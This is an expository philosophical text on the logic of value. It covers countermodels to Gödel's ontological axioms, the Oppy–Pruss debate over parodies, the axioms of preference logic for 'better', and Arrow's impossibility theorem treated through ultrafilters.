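Using fewer axioms can also bring back an old mistake. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller discuss a simplified system of Benzmüller's with only three axioms: being different from oneself is not positive, being Godlike is positive, and whatever a positive property implies is positive. "Implies" here is the plain "if" of Mally's logic, without "necessarily". Much as in Benzmüller's ultrafilter argument, the axioms entail that every world contains a Godlike being, but they do not entail the collapse. However, if every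 honest person in some world happens to be left-handed, and honesty is positive there, then left-handedness is positive there too. Mally's Law I similarly implied that the sick thief ought to die.

Kovač's rule looks more ad hoc, since it sorts properties by the grammar of the formulas that define them, and grammar has no obvious connection to value. Koons has a better reason for his restriction, because how good a thing is plausibly depends on what the thing itself is like, not on the weather in Vienna. His restriction is too narrow to cover friendship, but we can debate that by considering what is good, without mentioning modal collapse.

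Gustafsson (2020), in *A patch to the possibility part of Gödel's Ontological Proof*, applies this kind of test to an earlier part of the argument. He argues that Gödel's proof that every positive property could have an instance relies on implausible assumptions about value, and he proves the same result using only principles he considers plausible. His proof is more than a patch in the sense used here, despite the paper's title, because readers can judge its principles as claims about value before knowing what the principles prove.

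## Unintended satisfiers of the axioms for positivity

Gödel's axioms are too strong because they imply modal collapse. They are also too weak, because they can be true when "positive" means something unrelated to value. A model with three people shows this, and we can check every axiom in it by hand.

### Three people and eight properties

Suppose there is only one world, accessible from itself, and only Ann, Ben and Carla exist there. With only one world, a property is determined by who has it, so there are exactly eight properties, one for each group of people, including the empty group and the group of all three. Let Ann be the only doctor, Ben the only dishonest person and Carla the only one with an even number of hairs. We choose one of the three and call a property positive if that person has it.

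| Who has it | Example | Positive if we choose Ann | Positive if we choose Ben | Positive if we choose Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | being different from oneself | no | no | no |
| Ann | being a doctor | yes | no | no |
| Ben | being dishonest | no | yes | no |
| Carla | having an even number of hairs | no | no | yes |
| Ann and Ben | having an odd number of hairs | yes | yes | no |
| Ann and Carla | being honest | yes | no | yes |
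| Ben and Carla | not being a doctor | no | yes | yes |
| everybody | being identical to oneself | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose we choose Ben, so that "positive" means "true of Ben". All of Scott's axioms hold.

- **Axiom 1:** Ben has exactly one of any property and its negation, so exactly one of them is positive.
- **Axiom 2:** If Ben has F, and everything that has F has H, then Ben has H.
- **Axiom 3:** Ben has all four positive properties. Ann and Carla do not, because they are honest. Being Godlike is therefore the same property as being dishonest, and it is positive because Ben has it.
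- **Axiom 4:** There is only one world, so a property that is positive there is positive at every accessible world.
- **Axiom 5:** Each person has just one essence, the property that nobody else has. In Ben's case this is being dishonest. Each essence has an instance at the only world, so all three people exist necessarily in Gödel's sense. Ben is one of them, so necessary existence is positive.

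The same reasoning works for Ann and for Carla, and no other choice of positive properties satisfies the axioms. There are 256 ways to divide the eight properties into positive and non-positive ones. Axiom 1 leaves sixteen, since the properties form four pairs, each a property and its negation, and exactly one of each pair must be positive. Axiom 2 leaves four. Three of these are in the table, and the fourth counts a property as positive if at least two of the three people have it. Under this majority rule, being honest, having an odd number of hairs and not being a doctor are all positive. Nobody has all three, so being Godlike is the empty property, which is not positive, and Axiom 3 fails.

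That leaves exactly three models, each with four positive properties and one Godlike person. The axioms give no reason to prefer the model in which the honest doctor is Godlike to the one in which the dishonest man is.

Adding more worlds to a model would not rule out unintended interpretations of "positive". Because of modal collapse, no world in a model of Scott's axioms has access to any other, so each works much like a model with only one world. If the axioms are true when "positive" expresses perfection, they are also true when it means "true of this teaspoon", provided that the teaspoon exists.

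### Neutral properties and added judgements

Axiom 1 requires either having an even number of hairs or not having an even number to be positive. If we choose Carla, having an even number is positive, and if we choose Ann or Ben, having an odd number is. Which property is positive depends only on how many hairs the chosen person has, not on the value of hair. With finitely many people and one world, Axiom 1 makes exactly half of all properties positive, however few of them matter. The philosopher Graham Oppy writes in an essay for *Inference* (2017) that most people who have considered this axiom think Gödel was wrong to accept it, and he names Koons as an exception.

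We can exclude Ben by adding the judgement that honesty is positive. Ann and Carla remain, and we could decide between them with a further judgement about doctors or hair.

With more individuals we need more judgements. Suppose there are eight individuals, one for each combination of having or lacking knowledge, kindness and courage. The judgement that knowledge is positive leaves four candidates for the Godlike being. Adding that kindness is positive leaves two, and adding that courage is positive leaves one.

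Two judgements would not be enough in general. Two properties picked in advance allow only four patterns of verdicts, so at least two of the eight individuals must fit the same pattern. Three properties give eight patterns, which is just enough. The number of judgements needed grows slowly with the number of individuals, since 33 well-chosen properties could distinguish eight billion people.

This minimum applies to a list of properties that has to work whichever individual we mean. If we already know that we mean Ann, we need only the single judgement that being identical to Ann is positive, but that judgement is useless to someone trying to find out what is good.

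Even a good list of judgements has unwelcome consequences. With eight individuals and one world there are 256 properties, of which 128 must be positive. Suppose that the individual with knowledge, kindness and courage also plays the violin. Our three judgements pick out a better individual than Ben, but together with the axioms they make all of her properties positive, including trivial ones such as playing the violin.

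### A model with two Godlike beings

If we drop the requirement that either a property or its negation be positive, having hair can be neutral, but there may be more than one Godlike being. Benzmüller's simplified system of three axioms is an example. In *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, he reports that a model finder produced a countermodel to the claim that there is at most one Godlike being.

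We can build such a model with the same three people. Let a property be positive if both Ann and Ben have it. The only positive properties are then being identical to oneself and having an odd number of hairs. Being different from oneself is not positive, because nobody has it. If Ann and Ben both have a property, they also both have whatever it implies. They are both Godlike, so being Godlike is positive. All three axioms are therefore true. Honesty is now neutral, because Ann has it and Ben doesn't.

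Scott's Axiom 1 rules this out, because it makes either being Ann or not being Ann positive, and Ann and Ben cannot share either property. The axiom therefore guarantees a single God, and it also requires any property concerning hair, or that property's negation, to be positive.

Without it, any non-empty group of the three people can be the Godlike ones, which gives seven models instead of three. In one of them everybody is Godlike, and being identical to oneself is the only positive property. Benzmüller correctly concludes from a similar model with two individuals that a maximal being, one with every positive property, need not be unique. The three-person example also shows that having every positive property can amount to very little when few properties are positive.

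### A model with no Godlike being

Benzmüller and Scott's programs could not prove that a Godlike being is possible unless they used Gödel's footnote, which extends his conjunction axiom from two positive properties to any number. Benzmüller has since shown that no proof exists without the footnote, by constructing a model in which the axioms without it are true and nothing is Godlike.

The model has one world and infinitely many individuals, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The positive properties form a non-principal ultrafilter, so no individual has all of them. For example, individual 7 lacks the positive property of being different from 7. This property is positive because an ultrafilter must contain either the set whose only member is 7 or the set of all the other individuals. If it contained the first, it would consist of exactly the sets that include 7, and so it would be principal. The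 same argument applies to every other individual.

The remaining axioms hold. For each property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and whatever a positive property implies is positive, because every ultrafilter meets these conditions. Positivity is rigid because there is only one world. Everything exists necessarily in Gödel's sense, with Scott's definition of essence, for the same reason as in the model with three people. The conjunction of any two positive properties is positive, so the conjunction of any finite number of them is too. Something always has all the properties in such a conjunction, but nothing has every positive property.

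Gödel's footnote and Scott's Axiom 3 both exclude the model, because each makes being Godlike a positive property, and a positive property must be able to have an instance.

The footnote is unnecessary if there are finitely many individuals and finitely many worlds. There are then finitely many properties, so we can reach the property of being Godlike by combining the positive ones two at a time. Benzmüller leaves open whether the axiom for two properties is enough with finitely many individuals and infinitely many worlds.

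This model corresponds to a view that somebody might hold. Suppose that the individuals' numbers rank them from worse to better, with no best individual. Only eight individuals fail to rank above 7, and a non-principal ultrafilter contains no finite set, so ranking above 7 is positive. For the same reason, ranking above any given number is positive. Someone who thinks that goodness has no upper limit can therefore accept that any two positive properties are compatible and still reject the footnote. Gödel needs the footnote, or something like it, to rule out this view, so the footnote is a substantive generalisation of the axiom for two properties.

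### Oppy's lesser gods

In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo objected that Anselm's argument could be used to prove that a perfect island exists. In *Godelian Ontological Arguments* (1996), Oppy tried something similar with Anderson's version of Gödel's argument, in which the properties a Godlike being has necessarily are exactly the positive ones.

Oppy calls a being God*-like if its essential properties are exactly the positive ones, except for some that we leave out. We might leave out kindness, for example. He replaces the axiom that being Godlike is positive with the axiom that being God*-like is positive, adds that necessary existence is not among the properties left out, and keeps the other axioms. The same steps as before then prove that there is necessarily a God*-like being.

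If necessary existence, knowledge, power and kindness were the only positive properties, we could leave out any combination of the last three. This would give us eight necessary beings, including God. Oppy does not think any of them exist. He argues that atheists and agnostics have no more reason to accept Gödel's premises than the premises for one of the lesser gods, so they can reasonably reject them all.

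A defender could add an axiom that anything with necessary existence and some other positive property must have all the positive ones. Oppy replies that this is a very strong assumption, which would trouble anyone who believes numbers exist necessarily. He also offers a second parody, which replaces "positive" throughout with "positive**", a term that applies to only some of the positive properties, including necessary existence. It also replaces the defender's added axiom, and the argument yields a being whose essential properties are exactly the positive** ones.

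### Pruss's reply

In *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended*, Alexander Pruss argues that the lesser gods are not on a par with God. He appeals to Axiom E: if a property is positive, then lacking it as an essential property is not positive. For example, if kindness is positive, then not being essentially kind is not positive.

Suppose that we leave out kindness, as in the example above.

1. A God*-like being does not have kindness as an essential property. Being God*-like therefore implies not being essentially kind.
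2. Being God*-like is positive, according to Oppy's axiom. By Axiom 2, not being essentially kind is positive too.
3. Kindness is positive, so by Axiom E not being essentially kind is not positive, which contradicts step 2.

Anderson's axioms already imply Axiom E. A Godlike being has every positive property essentially, so being Godlike implies being essentially kind. By Axioms 3 and 2, being essentially kind is positive, and by Axiom 1 its negation is not positive. Pruss makes the same point in reverse, arguing that Gödel's argument is unsound if Axiom E is false.

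So nobody can consistently accept both Oppy's axiom and the axiom it replaces, at least with the same meaning of "positive". But the atheist would not accept both anyway. The dispute depends on whether there is more reason to accept one than the other, and Pruss can answer that only if Axiom E is plausible on its own.

Pruss himself gives a reason to doubt Axiom E. Creating a horse out of nothing seems positive, but a being that did so essentially could not have refrained from creating a horse, which would be a limitation. Pruss therefore revises the argument to work without the axiom. He calls a property strongly positive if having it essentially is positive, and weakly positive if it is positive but not strongly so. In the revised argument, God's essential properties are exactly the strongly positive ones. These may include kindness, but they do not include creating a horse.

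Pruss then shows that Oppy's assumptions are consistent only if the properties left out are exactly the weakly positive ones. If we kept a weakly positive property, a God*-like being would have it essentially. Having it essentially would then be positive by Axiom 2, so the property would be strongly positive after all. If we left out a strongly positive property, having it essentially and not having it essentially would both be positive, which contradicts Axiom 1. The only consistent God*-like being is therefore the God of Pruss's revised argument.

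This refutes the first parody and shows why subtracting properties from God could not work. In S5, if a being is not essentially kind, it is necessarily not essentially kind. So when we remove kindness from God's essential properties, we have to add the property of not being essentially kind. The lesser god then has an essential property that God lacks, and the axioms require that property to be positive.

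The second parody has the same difficulty if we keep Gödel's own axioms for "positive". Suppose that kindness is positive but not positive**. Then not being essentially kind is positive**, and so it is also positive, since everything positive** is positive. But being essentially kind is positive too, and Axiom 1 doesn't allow a property and its negation to both be positive.

In the table of three people, too, nobody's properties are a subset of anybody else's. Ben lacks Ann's honesty, but he has the property of being dishonest, which she lacks. The axioms do admit rivals to God, but these are different individuals with different positive properties, and we cannot get them by removing properties from God.

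Michael Gettings also argued in 1999 that the parodies fail. In *Response to Gettings* (2000), Oppy agreed "more or less" but disputed whether one of the axioms in Gettings's reply belonged to Gödel's argument. Oppy's abstract for the 1996 paper now states that its parody fails and refers readers to the response for a patch. *Gödel's Ontological Argument, Positive Properties, and Gaunilist Objection* (2021) reviews this debate and concludes that Gödel's argument is immune to Oppy's objection. Pruss's proof supports that conclusion for the lesser gods, but Oppy has since found better parodies.

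### Natural properties and a godless beginning

Oppy's next parody was a response to an improved argument that Pruss published later, so it does not address Axiom E directly. In *Pruss's Ontological Arguments*, Oppy grants that his old parody does not work against this argument, and he simplifies it to three premises:

- if a property is positive, its negation is not;
- whatever a set of positive properties jointly implies is positive;
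- necessary existence, essential omnipotence, essential omniscience and essential perfect goodness are all positive.

The first two premises imply that a single thing could have all the properties in any set of positive properties. If nothing could have them all, all but one of them would jointly imply the negation of the remaining one. That negation would then be positive, which the first premise rules out. By the third premise, there could be a necessary being with God's attributes, so in S5 there is one.

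This reasoning does not depend on what "positive" means. Oppy replaces it with "natural", and calls a property natural if having it does not imply that anything supernatural exists, but lacking it does. Being a stone is not natural in this sense, because something can fail to be a stone without anything supernatural existing. But existing in a world without God seems to be natural, at least to someone who doubts that there is a God. If something lacks this property, it shares its world with God, who is supernatural.

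The first two premises seem as plausible for "natural" as for "positive". It follows that something could exist in a world without God, so God might not have existed. Since God is supposed to exist necessarily, S5 implies that there is no God.

Oppy does not consider this a proof of atheism. A theist who believes that God exists necessarily will object that nothing could exist in a world without God. An impossible property implies every property, so it cannot belong to a family that satisfies the first two premises. But an atheist can likewise object that nothing could have all of God's attributes. The two arguments have the same form and opposite conclusions, and we would already have to know whether God exists to know which one has true premises.

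In the *Inference* essay, Oppy gives an example closer to our three people. Suppose that every possible world begins with the same initial singularity, the state from which our universe emerged, and that worlds differ only because chance events turn out differently. There are no gods, and only the singularity exists necessarily. Let "positive" mean "essential to the singularity".

The properties essential to the singularity satisfy the axioms for positivity. If a property is essential to the singularity, its negation is not. Whatever its essential properties jointly imply is also essential to it. These properties include necessary existence and the property of having all of them essentially. The axioms therefore imply that a necessary being exists, but in this model that being is the singularity. Unlike the model in which Ben is Godlike, this one allows contingent events, so requiring that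 a model avoid modal collapse does not rule it out.

Pruss was right about the lesser gods, but the singularity is a more serious problem for Gödel's argument. Axiom E does not help, because if a property is essential to the singularity, then so is having that property essentially. To exclude the singularity, a defender has to claim that some property, such as knowledge, is positive and that the singularity lacks it. A theist can make this claim, but it is a value judgement that does not follow from the axioms. Using it to prove that God exists also requires assuming that knowledge is compatible with the other positive properties.

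### Giving "positive" a meaning

In a letter to *Inference* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf proposed that a property is positive if it is better to have it than to lack it. This would exclude Ben, because it is not better to be dishonest than to be honest.

Oppy replied that the definition conflicts with Axiom 2. Suppose it is better to be good than not to be. Being good implies being either good or a mass murderer, so by Axiom 2 it must be better to have that property too. But for a mass murderer, it would be better to lack it.

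One of Metcalf's defences compares the property to a gamble. Suppose you can pay $100 for an equal chance of receiving one of two envelopes. The first contains $200, and the second is equally likely to contain $200, $100 or nothing. The average payout is $150, so it is worth paying. Similarly, he suggests, having a property could be better on balance than not having it if one half is certain to be good and the other might be neutral or bad. This may be a reason to want the property before we know which half will be true of us. But Axiom 2 has to hold for particular beings, and Oppy doubts that we could argue that it was better for Hitler to be "good or a mass murderer" than not to be.

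Impossible properties raise another problem. Oppy argues that if nothing could be omnipotent, it is better not to be omnipotent, so we cannot establish that omnipotence is positive without first assuming that it is possible. Metcalf objects that a property might be good-making even if nothing could have it. He suggests replacing "positive" with "positive-if-possible", which applies to any property that would make its bearer better if something could have it.

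However, Axiom 2 prevents this from working. An impossible property implies every property, so if even one were positive-if-possible, Axiom 2 would make every property positive-if-possible, including dishonesty. To avoid this, Metcalf has to assume that every positive-if-possible property is possible, which is what Gödel wanted the axioms to prove.

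## Axioms for "better" and the theorems they prove

Metcalf's definition of "positive" assumes that we already understand "better". In 1919 the American philosopher Albert Brogan, in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, proposed building the whole theory of value on that word. He called something good if its existence is better than its non-existence, and bad if its non-existence is better. He argued that we cannot instead define "better" through "good" and "bad". A good thing is better than a bad one, but to compare two good things we have to ask which has more goodness, and "has more goodness" just means "is better".

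Brogan gave definitions but no list of axioms. The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén published one in *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright followed with *The Logic of Preference* (1963).

### Expansion and contraposition

Both systems compare states of affairs, which may overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the example of preferring a dog to a cat. Since one can have both, it is unclear what exactly is being compared. Halldén's answer is that we compare having a dog and no cat with having a cat and no dog. Writing p > q for "p is better than q", we get the principle of conjunctive expansion:

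p > q if and only if (p & ¬q) > (q & ¬p)

Von Wright supported the principle by treating preferences as preferences between changes. Suppose Ann prefers having a dog to having a cat. If she has both, she would rather lose the cat than the dog. If she has neither, she would rather get only a dog than only a cat. If she has only a dog, she would rather keep it than exchange it for a cat, and if she has only a cat, she would rather exchange it for a dog. In all four cases she ends up with one animal, and she prefers it to be the dog.

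The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents Halldén's Theory A with eight postulates. "Better" is asymmetric and transitive. "Equally good" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. If p is better than q, and q and r are equally good, then p is better than r. The last two postulates are conjunctive expansion for "better" and for "equally good".

One theorem is contraposition: if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. The proof is short.

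1. By expansion, ¬q > ¬p holds if and only if (¬q & ¬¬p) > (¬p & ¬¬q).
2. Removing the double negations and changing the order gives (p & ¬q) > (q & ¬p).
3. By expansion again, this holds if and only if p > q.

So anyone who rejects contraposition also has to reject expansion.

Contraposition has some attractive consequences. For example, it lets us prove that if p and q are each exactly as good as their own negations, then neither is better than the other, as we would expect. If p were better than q, then by contraposition not-q would be better than not-p. Since not-q is exactly as good as q, and not-p is exactly as good as p, q would also be better than p, which asymmetry rules out.

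The postulates also have an unintended model, in which "better" means "more probable" and "equally good" means "equally probable". Asymmetry and transitivity obviously hold. Expansion holds because removing the cases in which both p and q are true lowers both probabilities by the same amount. Contraposition holds too. If rain is more probable than snow, then the absence of snow is more probable than the absence of rain. If we define "good" as "better than its negation", it means "more probable than not" in this model.

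Von Wright added a stronger principle, amplification: if p is better than q, then p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r, where r is any simple statement that does not occur in p or q. So p must be better than q whatever else is the case, provided that everything else is the same on both sides. The principle is very demanding, since having an umbrella may be better than having sunglasses when it rains but not when the sun shines.

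Amplification also has absurd consequences without the restriction on r. Let r be "p and q". Then "p with r" and "q with r" both amount to "p and q", so p can be better than q only if "p and q" is better than itself. Asymmetry rules that out, so nothing would be better than anything. Most axioms in logic remain true when we replace a simple statement with a complex one, but von Wright's system has to prohibit such substitutions.

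### Happy egrets and stones

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected contraposition in 1966. It is better that there are happy egrets than that there are stones. By contraposition, it would then be better that there are no stones than that there are no happy egrets. But neither absence has any value, so neither is better than the other.

A defender of Halldén can reply that the example changes what we are comparing. A world with happy egrets but no stones is better than a world with stones but no happy egrets. On the expanded reading, "no stones is better than no happy egrets" compares the same two worlds, so it is true.

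This reply works for choices between packages, but Chisholm and Sosa were writing about intrinsic value, the value a state of affairs has considered on its own. Considering the absence of stones on its own means leaving out any happy egrets. Their example therefore shows that the axioms fit "better" as applied to packages but not as applied to intrinsic value.

Brogan's own views also conflict with contraposition. He held that negative facts, such as that A does not like B, are all equal in intrinsic value. Suppose that p and q are positive facts and that p is better than q. Contraposition then implies that not-q is better than not-p, but both are negative facts, so they should be equal. So if we accept both Brogan's claim and contraposition, no positive fact is better than another, and happiness is no better than agony.

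### Defining "good" through "better"

Without contraposition, Brogan's definition of "good" gives odd results. If the definition applies to every state of affairs, then there being no happy egrets is bad, because it is worse than its negation. Brogan avoided this by calling only positive facts good or bad.

Chisholm and Sosa used different definitions, which Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets out as follows.

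- **Same value:** p and q have the same value if neither is better than the other.
- **Indifferent:** p is indifferent if it has the same value as its negation.
- **Neutral:** p is neutral if it has the same value as something indifferent.
- **Good:** p is good if it is better than something indifferent.
- **Bad:** p is bad if something indifferent is better than it.

Suppose the existence of happy egrets has value 1, the existence of suffering egrets has value −1, and the other states in the table have value 0.

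| State of affairs | Value | Compared only with its negation | Chisholm and Sosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are happy egrets | 1 | good | good |
| There are no happy egrets | 0 | bad | neutral |
| There are stones | 0 | indifferent | indifferent |
| There are no stones | 0 | indifferent | indifferent |
| There are suffering egrets | −1 | bad | bad |
| There are no suffering egrets | 0 | good | neutral |

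The table shows why Chisholm and Sosa need both "neutral" and "indifferent". The absence of happy egrets is not indifferent, because its negation is better, but it has the same value as the existence of stones and is therefore neutral. The last row is more debatable because many people would call the absence of suffering good, although they may only mean that it is better than suffering.

These definitions work only if something is indifferent. Otherwise nothing could be good, bad or neutral, however much better some things were than others. Zimmerman accepts this assumption, but he objects that the definitions then give every state of affairs a value. If p is neither better nor worse than something indifferent, it counts as neutral, even if that is only because we cannot compare the two.

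Zimmerman suggests that "Smith is pleased" is neither good, bad nor neutral, because it leaves out what we would need to know to evaluate it. Smith may be pleased at something harmless or at Jones's pain, and many philosophers think pleasure at another's pain is bad. The same may be true of "Jones is pleased to degree 20" if the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, since the statement doesn't mention duration.

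He therefore proposes that a state of affairs has value only if it is better or worse than something, and that only states with value can have the same value, a condition Brogan had already imposed. This means giving up Chisholm's axiom that if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r. Suppose p is a pleasure of intensity 10 and duration 5, with a value of 50, r is one of intensity 20 and duration 2, with a value of 40, and q is a pleasure of unstated duration. Then p is not better than q and q is not better than r, but p is better than r.

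Both ways of defining "good" and "bad" have another problem. A pessimist may think that everything is bad, although some things are worse than others. If a bad thing is one whose negation is better, then its negation cannot also be bad. If a bad thing is one that is worse than something indifferent, then there has to be something indifferent, which is not bad. Under either definition, the pessimist contradicts herself by saying that everything is bad, but a definition should not settle whether her view is false. In *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, Gustafsson (2016) describes earlier definitions as ruling out some reasonable theories of value in this way. He discusses new definitions by Erik Carlson, who claims to have avoided the problem, though the title suggests that Gustafsson disagrees.

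The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has looked for definitions that need fewer assumptions about "better", beginning with *Defining "Good" and "Bad" in Terms of "Better"* (1990). One difficulty with the simple definition is that something can be better than a good thing without being good. Suppose Ann is certain to win either £1,000 or £2,000. Winning £1,000 is better than finding a £1 coin, but only finding the coin counts as good, because it is better than not finding one, while winning £1,000 is worse than its negation, which here means winning £2,000.

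Hansson's remedy is to call something good only if it, and everything at least as good as it, is better than its negation. Whatever is at least as good as a good thing is then good too. But this excludes the example by making finding the coin not good, since winning £1,000 is at least as good as finding the coin and is not better than its negation. Contraposition would also exclude the example, but it would make not finding the coin better than winning £2,000.

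Others have tried to define "better" through "good", despite Brogan's argument. Johan van Benthem suggested in 1982 that x is better than y if, when we consider only those two, x is good and y is not. One good novel can then be better than another, because only one of them need count as good when we compare the two. Another definition requires that y is bad and x is not, but the two definitions disagree if x is good and y is neither good nor bad. Hansson and Fenrong Liu proposed in 2014 that either condition should be enough. Their definition covers that case, but it is hard to see what "good among these two" means if not "better than the other one".

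### Doubts about transitivity

Even transitivity, one of the two axioms for "better than" we began with, is controversial. Imagine 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first contains no sugar and each of the others contains one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so we might call them equally good. If "equally good" is transitive, then the unsweetened cup is as good as the one with 999 grains. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee will deny this.

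That example concerns equality, but George Schumm described one for "better" itself. Three boxes each contain a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The first box has a nicer red ornament than the second, the second a nicer green one than the third, and the third a nicer blue one than the first. A buyer finds the other pairs of the same color equally attractive. She prefers the first box to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

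This example depends on the same feature as the coffee example. The buyer can tell the first red ornament from the second, but finds each of them as attractive as the third. If "equally attractive" were transitive for each colour, these comparisons would be impossible. So the case shows how someone's preferences can go in a circle, but not that the first box is really better than the second, the second than the third and the third than the first.

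The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more ambitious defence of transitivity. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and he thought the same was true of preference. On this view, transitivity is part of what "better" means, so somebody whose judgements go in a circle has misjudged something or is using the word differently. This is plausible when one person judges three boxes, but less clear for a group, whose comparisons can go in a circle even if each member's preferences are transitive.

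### Better for a group

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have to choose whether their village should build a library, a pool or a park.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | library | pool | park |
| Ben | pool | park | library |
| Carla | park | library | pool |

If the majority decides what is better, the park is better than the library, because Ben and Carla prefer it. The library is better than the pool, because Ann and Carla prefer it. But the pool is better than the park, because Ann and Ben prefer it. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

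The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether another rule could do better. Arrow's rules take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. All the rankings are complete and transitive, and may contain ties. He imposed four conditions, which *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh 2023) states as follows, apart from the notation.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
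- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person such that, whenever that person prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and finitely many people, no rule satisfies all four.

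Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. It rules out, for example, giving each person's first choice two points and their second choice one. Under that rule, every option in the table above gets three points. If Carla then moves the pool above the library and keeps the park first, the library falls to two points and the park beats it, although nobody has changed how they rank the park against the library. Someone who doesn't mind this can use the points system, which satisfies the other three conditions. But it gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the table shows Carla's true ranking, she can break the tie between the park and the library by pretending to prefer the pool to the library.

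### The proof with three voters

A coalition is *decisive* if, for any options x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition prefers x to y. A dictator is someone who is decisive alone.

The proof first shows that a coalition is decisive if it wins against everyone else on even one pair. Suppose the group ranks the park above the library when Ann prefers the park and the others prefer the library. Now let Ann rank the park first, the library second and the pool third, while Ben and Carla put the library first and the other two in any order.

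1. The group ranks the park above the library, by independence, because everybody's preference between those two is as before.
2. The group ranks the library above the pool, by unanimity.
3. By transitivity, the group ranks the park above the pool.

Ben and Carla could have ranked the park and the pool either way, so by independence Ann's preference between them determines the group's ranking of the two. Similar arguments show that her preference also decides every other pair, and the same reasoning applies to larger coalitions.

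Next, we show that either Ann is decisive or Ben and Carla together are. Let Ann rank the park first, the pool second and the library third, and let Ben and Carla both rank the library first, the park second and the pool third. If the group ranks the park above the library, Ann has won against the others and is decisive. If not, the library is at least as good as the park for the group. The park is better than the pool by unanimity, so the library is better than the pool. Only Ben and Carla prefer the library to the pool, so they have won against Ann and are decisive.

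If Ann is decisive, she is the dictator. If Ben and Carla are decisive together, we repeat the argument with Ben on one side and Ann and Carla on the other. If Ben is decisive alone, he is the dictator. Otherwise, Ben and Carla are a decisive pair, and so are Ann and Carla.

In that case, the preferences in the table make Carla the dictator. Ben and Carla prefer the park to the library, so the group does too. Ann and Carla prefer the library to the pool, so the group does too. By transitivity, the group ranks the park above the pool. But only Carla prefers the park to the pool, so the group's ranking follows her preference against those of both the others.

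Majority rule has no dictator because any two people are decisive together and no one is decisive alone. But the table shows that it cannot always produce a transitive ranking.

### Decisive coalitions as an ultrafilter

*Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann 1972) shows that if a rule satisfies the first three conditions and there are at least three options, its decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. The coalition of everyone is decisive, by unanimity, and the empty coalition is not. A decisive coalition remains decisive when more people join it. The overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive, as the last step with Carla illustrates. Exactly one of any coalition and its complement is decisive, as with Ann on one side and Ben and Carla on the other.

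With finitely many people, every ultrafilter is principal, so the decisive coalitions are exactly those that contain one particular person. That person is the dictator and corresponds to the Godlike person in the three-person models of Gödel's axioms.

The theorem can also be described in terms of models. Without the ban on dictators, "better for the group" could mean "better according to Ann", an unintended interpretation that satisfies the other conditions. The ban excludes this interpretation and the matching ones for Ben and Carla, which leaves none, so the conditions together are inconsistent.

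### Infinitely many voters

Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the four conditions are consistent if there are infinitely many voters. According to Eastaugh, Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof.

Number the voters 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take a non-principal ultrafilter of coalitions. Let the group rank x above y if the voters who prefer x to y form a coalition in the ultrafilter. For any two options, the voters divide into those who prefer the first, those who prefer the second and those who are indifferent. Exactly one of these three coalitions is in the ultrafilter, so the group always has a verdict. The verdicts are transitive because the overlap of two coalitions in the ultrafilter is also in it. Unanimity and independence follow from the rule. No voter is a dictator, because the coalition of all the other voters is in the ultrafilter and can overrule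 that voter.

Economists use infinite societies as models of large economies, so the result is more than a curiosity. But the voting rules it allows still concentrate power. If we sort the voters into a hundred groups by the last two digits of their numbers, exactly one group is decisive. If none were, the complement of each would be decisive, and so would the overlap of all the complements, which is impossible because that overlap is empty. Perhaps the voters whose numbers end in 37 always get their way. We can then divide them by the digit before the 37, and one of the ten smaller groups is decisive, and so on forever. Kirman and Sondermann's phrase "invisible dictators" fits this situation, in which power belongs to ever smaller groups but never to one person.

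Nobody could use such a rule either, because nobody can write down a non-principal ultrafilter in full. Fishburn's theorem requires these ultrafilters. Eastaugh notes that, under the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, the theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter.

H. Reiju Mihara showed in the 1990s that the problem remains even if we consider only coalitions whose membership a computer program can check. Any rule for such a society that satisfies Arrow's conditions would let us determine whether any given program eventually stops, which no program can do. Eastaugh strengthens the result by describing a society with even fewer coalitions for which the same is true. Arrow's own theorem, by contrast, needs only very elementary arithmetic.

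### Comparing people and populations

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, and rankings don't show how strongly anybody prefers one option to another or who is worse off. This restriction reflects the economics of the time. Vilfredo Pareto had argued that economists should use only rankings because they could not measure pleasure accurately, and economists in the 1930s took this view further.

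The economist Amartya Sen replied that the impossibility disappears if we can compare welfare between people. We need to know how Ann's gain compares with Ben's loss, and measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately doesn't tell us that. Suppose we can make such comparisons, and the following numbers represent how well off each person would be.

| | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
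| Ann | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Everyone's ranking is the same as before, but the group's ranking no longer has to be cyclic. If we rank the options by total welfare, the pool comes first, then the park, then the library. This rule satisfies unanimity and has no dictator. It also satisfies a version of independence that requires the comparison between two options to depend only on how well off people would be under those two.

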